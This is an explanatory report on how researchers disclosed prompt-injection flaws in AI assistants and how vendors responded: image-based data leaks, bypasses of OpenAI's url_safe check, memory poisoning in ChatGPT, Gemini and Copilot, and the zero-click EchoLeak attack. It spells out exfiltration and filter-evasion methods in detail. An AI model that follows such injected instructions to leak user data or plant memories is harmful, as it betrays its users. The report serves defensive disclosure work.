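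On 13 November 2023 Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI again, with a different demonstration. OpenAI had just let subscribers build and share custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. Rehberger built one that offered to play tic-tac-toe, but first asked for the player's email address and password and sent them to his server through a hidden picture. According to Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*, OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two follow-up messages. It is unclear from the label whether the triager had in mind the fraudulent GPT, which OpenAI may have regarded as a breach of its usage rules, or the picture leak, which it had already declined to fix.

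Rehberger published the demonstration on 12 December. About a week later, ChatGPT's web app began checking pictures before displaying them. It is unknown whether the publicity caused the change.

| Product | Reported | First known decision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 April 2023 | Acknowledged | Fix confirmed 15 June 2023 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 9 April 2023 | "Won't fix" | Partial check in late December 2023 |
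| Bard (Google) | 19 September 2023 | Not recorded | Fix confirmed 19 October 2023 |
| NotebookLM (Google) | 4 December 2023 | Confirmed | Fix in place by 19 April 2024 |

Rehberger's accounts of Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Bard mention neither a CVE nor a payment. The vendors are hard to rank because Google's own response times varied widely. It dealt with the Bard leak in a month but took much longer with NotebookLM (last row of the table), which answers questions about documents a user uploads. Google confirmed the picture leak in NotebookLM but had done nothing about it after 132 days, when Rehberger published Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* (2024). The NotebookLM team then contacted him and fixed the leak within days.

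Microsoft also had to fix the leak more than once, because a fix in one team's chat window did not protect a window built by another team. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes a variant in a tool for testing models. In June 2024, Microsoft's GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from showing pictures from untrusted sites, according to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* (2024).

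### url_safe

OpenAI's check, called url_safe, works differently from a Content Security Policy. When an answer contains a picture, the web app first sends the picture's address to OpenAI's server and loads the picture only if the server replies that the address is safe.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* calls this check a step in the right direction and lists three weaknesses. The first was that the app itself had to request the check, so OpenAI had to add it to each app separately. The iPhone app did not have it, and the original attack still worked there.

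Another problem was that OpenAI did not publish its test for a safe address, whereas anyone can read a site's Content Security Policy in a browser. Rehberger found that the server approved one picture on his own site and rejected another whose name differed by a single letter. He wondered whether the server checked Microsoft's Bing search index to see which pictures already existed.

The third weakness was that data could still get out in small amounts. Instead of attaching a whole summary to one address, an attacker could prepare a separate picture for each letter of the alphabet and have the assistant display them in the order that spelled out the data. Of the 36 letters and digits Rehberger tried, nine got through. The method was slow and fairly conspicuous, but it worked. He suggested that OpenAI limit the number of pictures in an answer.

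Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the check a "half-baked solution" and predicted that somebody would find a way to disguise data as part of an address it accepts. The simpler alternative he described was to block all pictures from outside sites. OpenAI has never had to explain publicly why it chose otherwise, but a plausible reason is that some plugins depended on outside pictures.

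### Two reports that url_safe could be evaded

Rehberger reported several ways around the check in October 2024 and presented some at that year's Black Hat Europe conference. The security software company Tenable reported another on 10 December 2024. Both findings exploited the same mistake of trusting an entire site when strangers can control part of it.

Tenable's advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (TRA-2025-06) rated the flaw medium severity. OpenAI's server approved every address on bing.com, including the links in Bing's search results, which forward visitors to other sites. An approved address could therefore lead to a site that the server would have rejected.

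OpenAI acknowledged the report the day it arrived, and on 3 January 2025 it added another person to the conversation. Tenable then asked for updates five times between 12 January and 4 March. Tenable's timeline shows no reply, and the flaw still worked when it published the advisory.

The medium rating looks fair, because this evasion was not much use alone. In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* explained why. Attackers can't edit Bing's forwarding links, so they couldn't add a conversation summary to one and had to go back to sending one letter at a time. ChatGPT also uses a separate model to read web pages, and that model can't see the user's memories or chats. Tenable had to get its instructions from that model into the main conversation before it could steal anything, which it did.

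Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven problems described in *HackedGPT*, and that several of its demonstrations still worked with GPT-5. One of them used the Bing links to send out private data through images. If OpenAI closed that route, it did so long after the first report.

Rehberger's evasion was more serious because it could send a lot of data at once. url_safe approved the whole domain of a Microsoft cloud storage service, where any customer can open an account and read a log of the requests to it. An attacker could therefore have ChatGPT send data to an approved address and read it in the log. *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, which he published on Embrace The Red in 2025, shows a hostile document making ChatGPT send him a user's recent chat history. He wrote that he was surprised that some of the evasions he had reported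 in October 2024 still worked. He had asked OpenAI for an update several times in the month before publication and received none. He left the hostile text out of his post as a precaution.

He also recommended that OpenAI shorten the list of trusted sites, publish it, and let business customers set their own. By his account, OpenAI strengthened url_safe around August 2025, which stopped the attacks he had shown. Neither he nor Tenable reports that OpenAI denied the evasions were real. OpenAI no longer labeled the problem "won't fix", but for months the practical result for users was much the same.

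### Loading only addresses that are already public

In January 2026 OpenAI published the explanation of the check that Rehberger had been asking for since 2023. OpenAI says a list of trusted sites is not enough because many respectable sites forward visitors elsewhere, as Bing does, and because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

The current rule applies to the exact address. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, and keeps an index of the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to load a page or picture by itself, the system checks whether the address is in the index. If it is, ChatGPT loads it. If not, the system either tells ChatGPT to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from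 the conversation. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that, as he understands it, ChatGPT also accepts an address the user has typed into the chat.

An address that was on the public web before a conversation began is very unlikely to contain anything the user said in that conversation. In Rehberger's Bing Chat demonstration, the attacker's address contained a summary of roughly 200 characters, so no crawler would have seen it. The 2024 attack that got past url_safe through a storage service should also fail, because an address is no longer accepted just because its site is approved.

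But the attacker can still choose which public addresses the assistant loads, and in what order, and that choice can carry information. If an attacker has *n* indexed addresses, each request can convey at most log₂ *n* bits. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, that is about five bits, or a single character. With 4,096 it is twelve bits. Rehberger thinks an attacker with a large website could use thousands, and says that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the letter-by-letter method. Copying a mailbox this way would take an impractical number of requests, but a six-digit login code contains only about 20 bits.

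Rehberger suggests that OpenAI stop the assistant from loading the same address twice in one session, or store each page for a few minutes so that repeated requests never reach the attacker. Either change would make it harder to spell out a message that contains repeated letters. He had not checked whether OpenAI already does either.

OpenAI claims only that the rule stops the assistant from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It does not promise that a page is truthful, that a site won't try to trick the user, or that a page contains no harmful instructions. Rehberger notes that the rule does not prevent prompt injection itself, and he worries that some of OpenAI's own developers may not know the rule exists. That worry had some basis, since PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* reported that the page where developers review the logs of their OpenAI-based apps displayed pictures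 insecurely.

For people who want more certainty, OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that it began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says the mode "deterministically disables" features an attacker could use to extract data. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages and may not display pictures in ordinary answers. This is close to the blanket ban Willison described in 2023, although users have to turn the mode on. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that data could still leak through connected apps or undiscovered techniques. The mode does not change network access in Codex.

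### Google's rule for Gemini

Google is stricter about images than OpenAI is by default. Google says in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) that Gemini identifies external image URLs and does not display the images. It therefore considers Gemini immune to the image leak in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. Bard still displayed external images after the October 2023 fix, so Google must have tightened the rule later.

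As of June 2025, Google removed suspicious links from Gemini's answers with the help of Safe Browsing, its list of dangerous sites. OpenAI now does roughly the reverse, loading only addresses it knows to be public. A site that an attacker had just registered would probably pass Google's check but fail OpenAI's.

Checkmarx, another security company, reported this gap to Google on 5 October 2025. Gemini could still display a link with private data in its address, which would leak the data if the user clicked. Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". In its reply, which Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* prints in full, Google said the issue was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Checkmarx accepted the answer but thought Google should warn users. The reply is less generous than Google's reward table for AI flaws suggests, since a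 leak without the user's approval is one of the best-paid categories.

Google has since described firmer controls. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* says that fixed rules outside the model, alongside Safe Browsing, restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to, "because no detector catches every injection attempt". *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), by a member of Google's security team, adds that Google can change such rules through a simple update when a new attack appears, which is faster than retraining a model.

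Google is vaguer than OpenAI about what makes an address acceptable, so outsiders have less to test, though they can see some of the effects. Tenable's *The Trifecta*, whose title refers to three flaws in Gemini rather than to Willison's three conditions, found that Gemini sent links through a google.com address and cut short suspicious answers. Tenable therefore tried to get data out through the tools Gemini uses instead.

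### Whether the fault lies in the model or the display

The attack depends on both the model and the display. The hijacked model writes an image address that contains private data, and the display sends that address to the attacker because it loads whatever image the model specifies.

The case for blaming the display is stronger. In December 2023, ChatGPT's web app had the url_safe check and its iPhone app did not. The same service wrote the answers for both, but the original attack failed in the web app and worked in the iPhone app. Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat also stopped Rehberger's attacks, although the model still followed instructions in web pages.

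How a vendor classes the picture leak also matters in practice. An engineer can close it if it is a fault in the display, but as a fault in the model it becomes part of indirect prompt injection, which Gavish writes is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". In its 2023 reply, OpenAI seems to have classed it as neither, since it treated the display as working properly.

The fault is no longer limited to display, however. ChatGPT and Gemini now open web pages themselves, and a request from the vendor's own computers can carry data out as a picture does, without anything appearing on the user's screen. OpenAI's check therefore covers background requests as well as pictures. Rehberger reported in 2025 that another display feature, the web pages Copilot shows inside the chat, could also send data out. The rule should apply to any software that sends a request to an address the model has chosen.

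That makes the app's developer responsible, and the developer may not be the company that made the model. A company that builds its own chat window on OpenAI's models has to decide which images the window loads, and a better model would only make an attack less likely. When one company makes both the app and the model, as with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, it can't refer the report to anyone else. Users can do very little, because the browser requests the image's address before they can see it.

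Even so, vendors do not always classify a data leak through an image as a vulnerability. On 15 October 2025 Checkmarx reported to Microsoft that text on a website could make Copilot Chat send a secret key from a programmer's computer to an outside server through an image that never appeared. Checkmarx called the attack zero-click. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix, saying that the behaviour did not meet its classification for a vulnerability. It said that the attack needed several actions that users don't take by default and did not reproduce reliably, and that the product displayed warnings. It added that its assessment assumes people review and trust the code they run, and that its engineers would look at making the behaviour clearer to users.

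Checkmarx conceded part of this, saying that getting the assistant to read the hostile page could be somewhat complicated. GitHub had also blocked pictures from untrusted sites in Copilot Chat the year before, so Checkmarx may have found a way around that block or used different settings. The unreliable reproduction is a better reason for the verdict than the number of user actions, because Microsoft considers how easy an attack is to carry out. The number of actions doesn't explain it, since under Microsoft's bug bar, stealing another user's data is Important even when the victim has to click more than once. Checkmarx recommended that assistants running on the web enforce a strict Content Security Policy, the change Rehberger had noticed in Bing Chat in June 2023.

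## Memory poisoning: whether a false stored memory is a security flaw

Once assistants began to keep notes about their users, a hostile document could plant false ones that affected later conversations on unrelated subjects. Johann Rehberger reported false memories to OpenAI and Google in 2024 and to Microsoft in 2025. OpenAI decided that they were not a security matter, Google rated the risk as low, and Microsoft fixed the flaws.

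### How an assistant comes to remember something false

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The model saves memories by calling a tool, a small program that OpenAI makes available to it during a conversation. If a user writes "please remember that I like cookies", the model passes that fact to the tool, which stores it, and the app displays "Memory updated". ChatGPT's software then adds the stored entries to the text the model receives at the start of each new conversation. Rehberger learned this by getting ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*.

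In June 2026, people still created saved memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot by telling it to remember something, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Two Microsoft 365 Copilot Changes That Just Make Sense* (2026). The settings menu has no "add" option, which the article suggests may be because Copilot has to process a sentence to recognise it as an instruction to remember. Saving memories this way is convenient, but the model has to work out who is asking, and a sentence in a stranger's document can look much like a request from the user.

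In 2024 Rehberger tried three ways of getting such a sentence into ChatGPT: a document in a connected Google Drive account, an uploaded image and a web page. The document and the image worked. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from the web page. He suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a protection, but he found ways around it that worked some of the time. He could also add dozens of false entries at once, or delete all the real ones.

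Once the false entry is saved, the attacker no longer needs the document. The assistant loads the entry with the user's real preferences in every new conversation, and nothing makes the model treat it differently. Closing the chat does not remove it. Microsoft says that in Microsoft 365 Copilot, even after a chat is deleted, the memories saved from it remain until the user deletes them in the settings.

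### OpenAI and SpAIware

Rehberger reported the ChatGPT memory flaw in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and told him the flaw was not a security vulnerability. He disagreed, because the attack changes data stored in the user's profile and affects all later conversations. He does not quote OpenAI's reasoning but wrote that he would like to understand it.

OpenAI's position has some merit. Rehberger notes that ChatGPT sometimes calls its tools at random, so a false memory can appear without an attacker, as an ordinary model error. A false memory that the user likes cookies also only changes ChatGPT's answers slightly, and OpenAI's bounty rules exclude that kind of effect.

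But OpenAI's usual reason for keeping a problem out of the security process, that it isn't a discrete bug, doesn't apply well to memory poisoning. Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT stop calling tools automatically once a conversation contains outside material, or show the user each memory change and let them accept or reject it. Ordinary software could enforce either rule, even if the model still followed injected instructions.

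In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a second report, which combined the memory flaw with the picture leak. OpenAI had released new ChatGPT apps for macOS and Android that year without the url_safe check. In his demonstration, a web page made ChatGPT store an instruction to attach the user's messages to the address of an invisible picture. From then on, in every new conversation, ChatGPT sent his server everything the user typed and all of its own replies. He called the attack SpAIware.

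OpenAI fixed the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app in September 2024, and Rehberger presented the attack at the BSides Vancouver Island conference on 20 September. His timeline, in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, includes neither a CVE nor a payment. He writes that the fix only stopped the app from sending messages out through pictures, and that a website or document could still store false memories. In a statement quoted in CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT’s memory to expose a major security flaw*, OpenAI called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research".

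Both reports described essentially the same method of writing to memory. By June, however, Rehberger could show private messages arriving on his server, and OpenAI fixed the part that delivered them. The memory flaw remained. Memory was among the features affected by the seven ChatGPT problems Tenable described in November 2025, according to OODA Loop's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features*.

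### Google's low rating for Gemini

Google had tried to prevent this attack in Gemini. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* that Gemini generally does not use sensitive tools while processing outside content, and that the memory tool seemed to be one of them. He got around this by delaying the write. A hostile document made Gemini end its summary with a question and write to memory only if the user gave an ordinary answer such as "yes". Gemini then treated the write as the user's request. Rehberger had told Google about the delaying technique more than a year before he reported the memory flaw in December 2024.

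Google classed the flaw as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. It explained the rating to the news site Ars Technica, in a statement that Fudzilla reproduces. Google rated the likelihood low because an attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then into triggering the instructions. It rated the impact low because Gemini's memory has "a limited impact on a user session". Google added that the attack was not a "scalable, specific vector of abuse".

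The point about likelihood is partly right. The user has to reply after reading the summary, a step the ChatGPT attack did not need when it used a document. Gemini also displayed a notice with a link to the saved entries, and at the time Google offered the feature only to paying subscribers. But people routinely ask an assistant to summarise documents that someone else wrote, so an attacker hardly needs to trick them into doing it. Rehberger thought it would not be difficult to get a user to continue the conversation.

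Google's reason for rating the impact low is weaker, because memory is meant to affect later sessions. Rehberger's harmless demonstration made Gemini remember, falsely, that its user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. But Google's panel is supposed to judge the worst case, and he had already shown publicly that a memory in ChatGPT could contain instructions to steal data. The low rating would make more sense if Google believed that Gemini gave such instructions no way to send data out, but the company did not say so in its statement.

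Rehberger mentions no payment, and Google's abuse rules did not provide for one at that rating. According to the ticket, the product team might still fix the flaw. Rehberger promised to update his post if it did, but the post contains no update.

Google's rules have since become more favourable to such reports. The closest category in its 2025 AI programme, context manipulation (A3), excludes attacks that need significant action by the victim, so an attack like Rehberger's might be excluded if typing "yes" counts as significant. Since Rehberger's attack, Nassi, Cohen and Yair have demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini-powered assistants, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and listed "permanent memory poisoning" as one of five classes of threat.

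### Copirate 365

Microsoft added long-term memory to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and turned it on by default for business customers. Starting that October, Rehberger filed five tickets on Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version. He later presented the results as "Copirate 365" at the DEF CON hacker conference in Singapore.

The main flaw, the leak through small web pages that Copilot displayed in the chat, did not involve memory. In one demonstration on Embrace The Red, the victim opened a shared Word document and typed "hi there" to Copilot. Hidden text in the document made Copilot find an email containing a code and display a small web page that requested a file from Rehberger's server, with the email's contents in the file's address. The attack worked in the desktop and web versions of Word and in Excel. Microsoft's lists of approved addresses differed between the sites that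 host Copilot, and Rehberger concluded they were not a reliable boundary.

The memory flaws resembled those he had found in ChatGPT and Gemini. One document made Microsoft 365 Copilot store a preference for Mandarin, after which it answered English questions in Mandarin. Another removed memories, which would let an attacker cover their tracks. On 19 November 2025 he sent Microsoft a demonstration that combined the memory flaw with the leak. In it, the victim asked Copilot to summarize what looked like a biography of Albert Einstein and answered a question at the end. Copilot then stored an instruction to send out any password or code that the victim mentioned in later conversations.

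Rehberger gives these dates for the fixes, without saying which ticket covered which flaw:

| Product | Flaw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Documents could add or delete memories | Reported as fixed in December 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A stored instruction leaked data in later conversations | Reported as fixed on 6 December 2025 |
| Consumer Copilot | Documents could store false memories | Reported as fixed on 6 December 2025 |
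| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Web pages shown in the chat leaked data | Fixed on 5 March 2026 |
| Consumer Copilot | The assistant in the Edge browser leaked stored memories | Microsoft could no longer reproduce it in 2026 |

Microsoft dealt with the memory flaws three months before it closed the main leak, whereas OpenAI had closed the leak and left memory open to poisoning. It is unclear how robust Microsoft's memory fix is. Rehberger thinks it is probably a mix of further model training and filters on incoming text, which are both probabilistic defences.

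His timeline for the main leak includes the bounty of 17 December 2025. He does not say whether Microsoft also paid for the memory reports.

CVE-2026-24299 also describes only a leak. Microsoft published it on 19 March 2026, two weeks after the final fix. Its entry in the public CVE list, MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), has a CVSS score of 5.3 out of 10, based on a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity (unauthorised changes to data). If Microsoft had also entered a high loss of integrity, the score would have been 6.8. Microsoft itself rated the flaw Critical, according to STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026). A Microsoft advisory (2026) gives a similar "information disclosure" title to CVE-2026-24301, the one-click attack CoSnitch.

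Scoring the leak by itself is defensible, since a CVE covers one vulnerability and the leak worked without memory. But an administrator who reads the entry learns nothing about false memories. Microsoft says saved memories remain until the user deletes them, so a false memory planted before December 2025 may still be there unless Microsoft removed it.

Administrators would also struggle to find out when such an entry appeared. In April 2026 Rehberger pointed to a sentence in Microsoft's documentation: "Memory and personalization actions don't generate audit log entries in Purview." Companies use Purview to review who did what in their Microsoft accounts. The sentence was still there in May 2026. Microsoft stores memories in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Administrators can search that folder, delete entries or turn the feature off, but they can't restrict what Copilot saves.

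This may have improved since. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a feature, planned for September, that would let companies keep old versions of Copilot's memories for security investigations. An investigator could then see what a memory used to contain. However, Microsoft did not mention audit log entries, and old versions alone would not necessarily show which document caused a change.

### Companies that plant their own recommendations

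Rehberger's false memories were demonstrations, but in February 2026 researchers in Microsoft's Defender security group reported that ordinary businesses were trying the same thing on real users. They named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". They examined AI-related web addresses in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that tried to make an assistant remember the company favourably (Microsoft, 2026).

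Most big assistants accept links that open a new chat with a message already filled in. A company puts such a link behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". When a reader clicks it, the message asks the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Some messages inserted whole advertising texts. Several concerned health or finance, and one came from a security vendor. Website owners need no skill to do this, because free tools generate the buttons. According to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, the tools' makers promote them as a "growth hack" for being cited by AI models.

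The researchers counted attempts to poison assistants' memory, but they do not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry, or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. They say that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported in Copilot. Their sample came from email, so it can't show how common the buttons are on the web. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

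Even so, the study weakens one of the reasons for treating false memories as low risk. Google had called the Gemini attack unscalable, which was reasonable if each victim had to be tricked separately with a document. A button on a popular page can reach every reader without extra effort, and the company behind it has a lasting commercial reason to keep it there. A vendor that considers only the effect on one user will miss most of the harm. Google's reward grid included the number of users at risk, so its own method can account for this wider harm.

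The study does not prove that Google rated Rehberger's report wrongly, though. The researchers found attempts against Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok but not Gemini, although one website they pictured also had a button for Google's AI. The technique also differs from Rehberger's, because a link places the company's words in the user's own message box. A defence that treats documents and web pages as untrusted, as Gemini's did, would not detect anything unusual. The vendor would have to treat the link itself as untrusted, or ask the user before saving a memory.

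### A preference, a recommendation and a leak

Whether a false memory is a security flaw seems to depend on what the memory contains. A false preference for Mandarin is a nuisance that the user will notice at once and can delete. OpenAI's label would be adequate if false memories could do nothing worse.

In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, however, Rehberger stored a false preference that made ChatGPT respond to every later question, in any conversation, with a maintenance notice until the user found and removed the entry. Security engineers normally count the loss of a service as a security impact, and Google's current rules have a category for attacks that persistently stop a service from working for others. Both entries were preferences, and the attacker only had to write a different sentence. It therefore makes little sense for a vendor to rate the flaw by how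 harmless the reported example is.

Rehberger's view is that writing a false memory in itself breaks a security boundary. The best argument for this is that memory is supposed to hold what the user wants the assistant to know, and the assistant acts on it without checking again. A stranger's ability to put something in a user's account is not a flaw by itself, since an email inbox exists to receive messages from anyone.

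A planted recommendation is the hardest kind of memory entry to classify, because no data leaks and nothing stops working. Microsoft's bug bar gives no severity rating to an injection that only influences the model's output, and the Defender researchers' trusted-source entries do little more than that. But Microsoft could treat writing to the user's mailbox folder as a privileged action on the user's behalf, which would make it Important or Critical. Its fixes for Rehberger's memory reports suggest that it does not dismiss such writes as content issues, though it has not published a severity for them. OpenAI's safety programme looks for plausible and material harm, so it might accept an entry that steers someone's medical decisions but probably not one that promotes an invoicing tool.

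A planted recommendation is also harder for the user to catch than a distorted summary, which the user can check against the original document. Someone who asks for advice weeks after clicking a button has no document to compare with the answer and may not remember the button.

The rules are clearest for a stored instruction that leaks data, because all three vendors now treat an outsider's theft of a user's data as a reportable flaw. The dispute is over whether to fix the storing of the instruction or the leak. OpenAI's fix for SpAIware left false memories possible and depended on data having no other way out. Rehberger reported ways around url_safe a month after that fix, and some still worked when he wrote about them on Embrace The Red in 2025. An instruction stored in the meantime could probably have used one of them.

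Fixing only the memory half, by contrast, leaves the current conversation exposed. From December 2025 until March 2026, a hostile document could probably no longer make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data in later conversations, but it could still be used to steal an email in the current one.

Asking users to approve each new memory would make all of these entries harder to plant, including the ones that arrive through a button. Rehberger no longer thinks every new memory needs approval. He accepts automatic saving when the user's original message clearly includes a request for it, and otherwise wants the assistant to suggest a memory and wait for approval. But a "Summarize with AI" link would meet his condition for automatic saving, because the company writes the original message and includes the request in it.

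## Zero-click attacks: EchoLeak and its counterparts in ChatGPT and Gemini

A zero-click attack requires nothing from the victim beyond what they would have done anyway, unlike an attack that depends on a reader pressing a "Summarize with AI" button. In 2025 researchers described such zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini. All three vendors treated them as flaws to fix, although Microsoft told the public much more than OpenAI or Google did.

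### What the victim still has to do

The term "zero-click" comes from attacks on mobile phones, in which a message can compromise a phone before its owner opens it. An AI assistant usually does nothing until someone asks it something, so the victim of a zero-click attack on an assistant normally still has to ask something, but an ordinary question is enough, such as whether there are any meetings on Tuesday. The data then leaves without the victim opening a link, accepting an invitation or approving anything. The attacker also has to deliver the hostile text without the victim's help, so most of these attacks arrive as emails or calendar invitations, which anybody can send.

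Researchers roughly define zero-click attacks as those in which the user doesn't direct the assistant to the malicious content. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' own account, contrasts EchoLeak with earlier attacks in which users themselves pointed the assistant to a malicious page or file. *ZombieAgent*, by Radware, which sells network security products, describes two forms of one attack on ChatGPT. Radware calls it zero-click when ChatGPT comes across the hostile text in the user's inbox while doing another task there, and one-click when the user gives ChatGPT a hostile file.

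By that test, Johann Rehberger's memory attack on Gemini was not zero-click, because the user had to point Gemini at the hostile document. Checkmarx's description of its Copilot Chat attack as zero-click is also doubtful, because the assistant first had to read a particular web page.

Microsoft's bug bar reserves the Critical rating for injections that need no action from the victim, but Microsoft doesn't specify there whether asking Copilot a question counts as an action. It seems not to, because Microsoft recorded in MITRE's CVE list that EchoLeak needs no user interaction, even though the attack worked only if the victim used Copilot. Google seems to make a similar distinction, since the need to trick the victim counted against the Gemini memory attack. OpenAI has not published a view on this.

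Publicity for these attacks often omits the question the victim has to ask the assistant. When Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT, it said that data could leave "without any clicks, prompts or visible signs of compromise", but in the company's technical post on the same attack, the victim types a prompt. In a Fortune article on EchoLeak, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) wrote that Copilot scans email in the background and so reads the hostile message without being asked. Ravia describes Copilot retrieving the message in response to a question. An automatic attack would reach every employee with a mailbox, while one that depends on a question reaches only employees who ask the assistant something that leads it to the attacker's text.

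### How EchoLeak worked

Before Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question, it searches the company material that the employee is allowed to open, including email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. It adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email its employees, and Copilot searches those emails too.

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot behaves, according to Goldman. They then sent an email that read like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions that Copilot would follow. When the recipient later asked Copilot a work question, it retrieved the email together with the company's documents.

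Copilot would not retrieve the email for every question. It normally retrieves a message on one subject only when someone asks about that subject, so the researchers wrote a long email covering many topics that employees ask about. Ravia says this made Copilot retrieve it more often but doesn't say how often. His claim that the attack relies on no "specific user behavior" is fair if it means that many different questions, though not all, would work.

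Microsoft had three protections that might have stopped the leak, and the email got past all of them:

1. A filter checked incoming text for prompt injections. It did not recognise this one.
2. Copilot removed links and pictures that led outside the company from its answers. It missed them when the model wrote them in a less common form of Markdown.
3. A Content Security Policy stopped the browser from loading pictures from unapproved sites. The approved list included a Teams service that would fetch a page from any other site on request.

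Google's list for Bard and OpenAI's url_safe check had already failed in the same way as the third protection. Each approved a whole site even though strangers could use parts of it for their own purposes.

Copilot put the most sensitive information in its context into an image's web address. The browser requested the image through the Teams service, which passed the address on to the attacker's server. The attacker's email also told Copilot not to cite the email as a source. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study by two George Washington University researchers (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the user would have seen something like a broken image.

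Ravia describes two weaker versions that the researchers built first. In one, the victim had to click a link in Copilot's answer. In the other, a picture carried the data through a SharePoint site, but only if the victim had accepted the attacker's invitation to that site. All three versions used essentially the same hostile email and injection, and differed only in how the data got out. Under Microsoft's bug bar, that difference would have been enough to move the flaw from Important to Critical.

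The attack could leak only what was in Copilot's context when it answered, including the chat so far, any documents and messages it had retrieved for the question, and details such as the names of the user and the company. An attacker could not download the whole mailbox, but would get whatever the victim's question had brought up, which might well be confidential.

### When Microsoft fixed it

Accounts of the fix give different dates, partly because Microsoft needed more than one attempt.

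| Date in 2025 | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| January | Aim Labs reports the flaw to Microsoft | Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, in Goldman |
| 9 April | Microsoft reserves the identifier CVE-2025-32711 | MITRE |
| April | Microsoft tries a first fix | Gruss, in Goldman |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems | Gruss, in Goldman |
| May | Microsoft deploys a server-side fix | Reddy and Gujral |
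| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim publish | MITRE; Goldman |

Reddy and Gujral credit the May date to Aim Labs, but Ravia's post gives no date for the fix. Gruss told Goldman that the process took five months, roughly the time from the January report to publication. The accounts are compatible if Microsoft's April fix was incomplete and the company finished it in late May or early June. It would be wrong to say that Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in April, and the exact day of the final fix is not public. The 31 May date on Ravia's post doesn't help much, because Aim held back its findings until 11 June.

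Reddy and Gujral call the fixes "emergency patches", a description that hardly fits a five-month wait. Gruss considered the wait very long for a flaw of this kind. He said the attack was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them, and he recalled Microsoft's security staff calling the finding "super groundbreaking". Novelty can explain only part of the delay, since Microsoft had closed a data leak through images in Bing Chat two years earlier and had built protections against this type of attack into Copilot. The combination of gaps was new, and closing one of them in April evidently left others open.

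Microsoft told Goldman that Aim's report had let it deal with the flaw "before our customers were impacted", and that customers did not need to do anything. It rated the flaw Critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft published its advisory only for transparency, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*.

Microsoft's statement about customers means only that the company knew of no real attack. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk until shortly before publication, although he too had no evidence that anyone had targeted them. Microsoft did not explain how it had checked for attacks, but it was probably in a good position to check, because an attacker using Aim's method would have sent the stolen data through Microsoft's own Teams service. MITRE's entry includes an assessment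 by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, which also recorded no exploitation, but CISA may have relied on what Microsoft told it.

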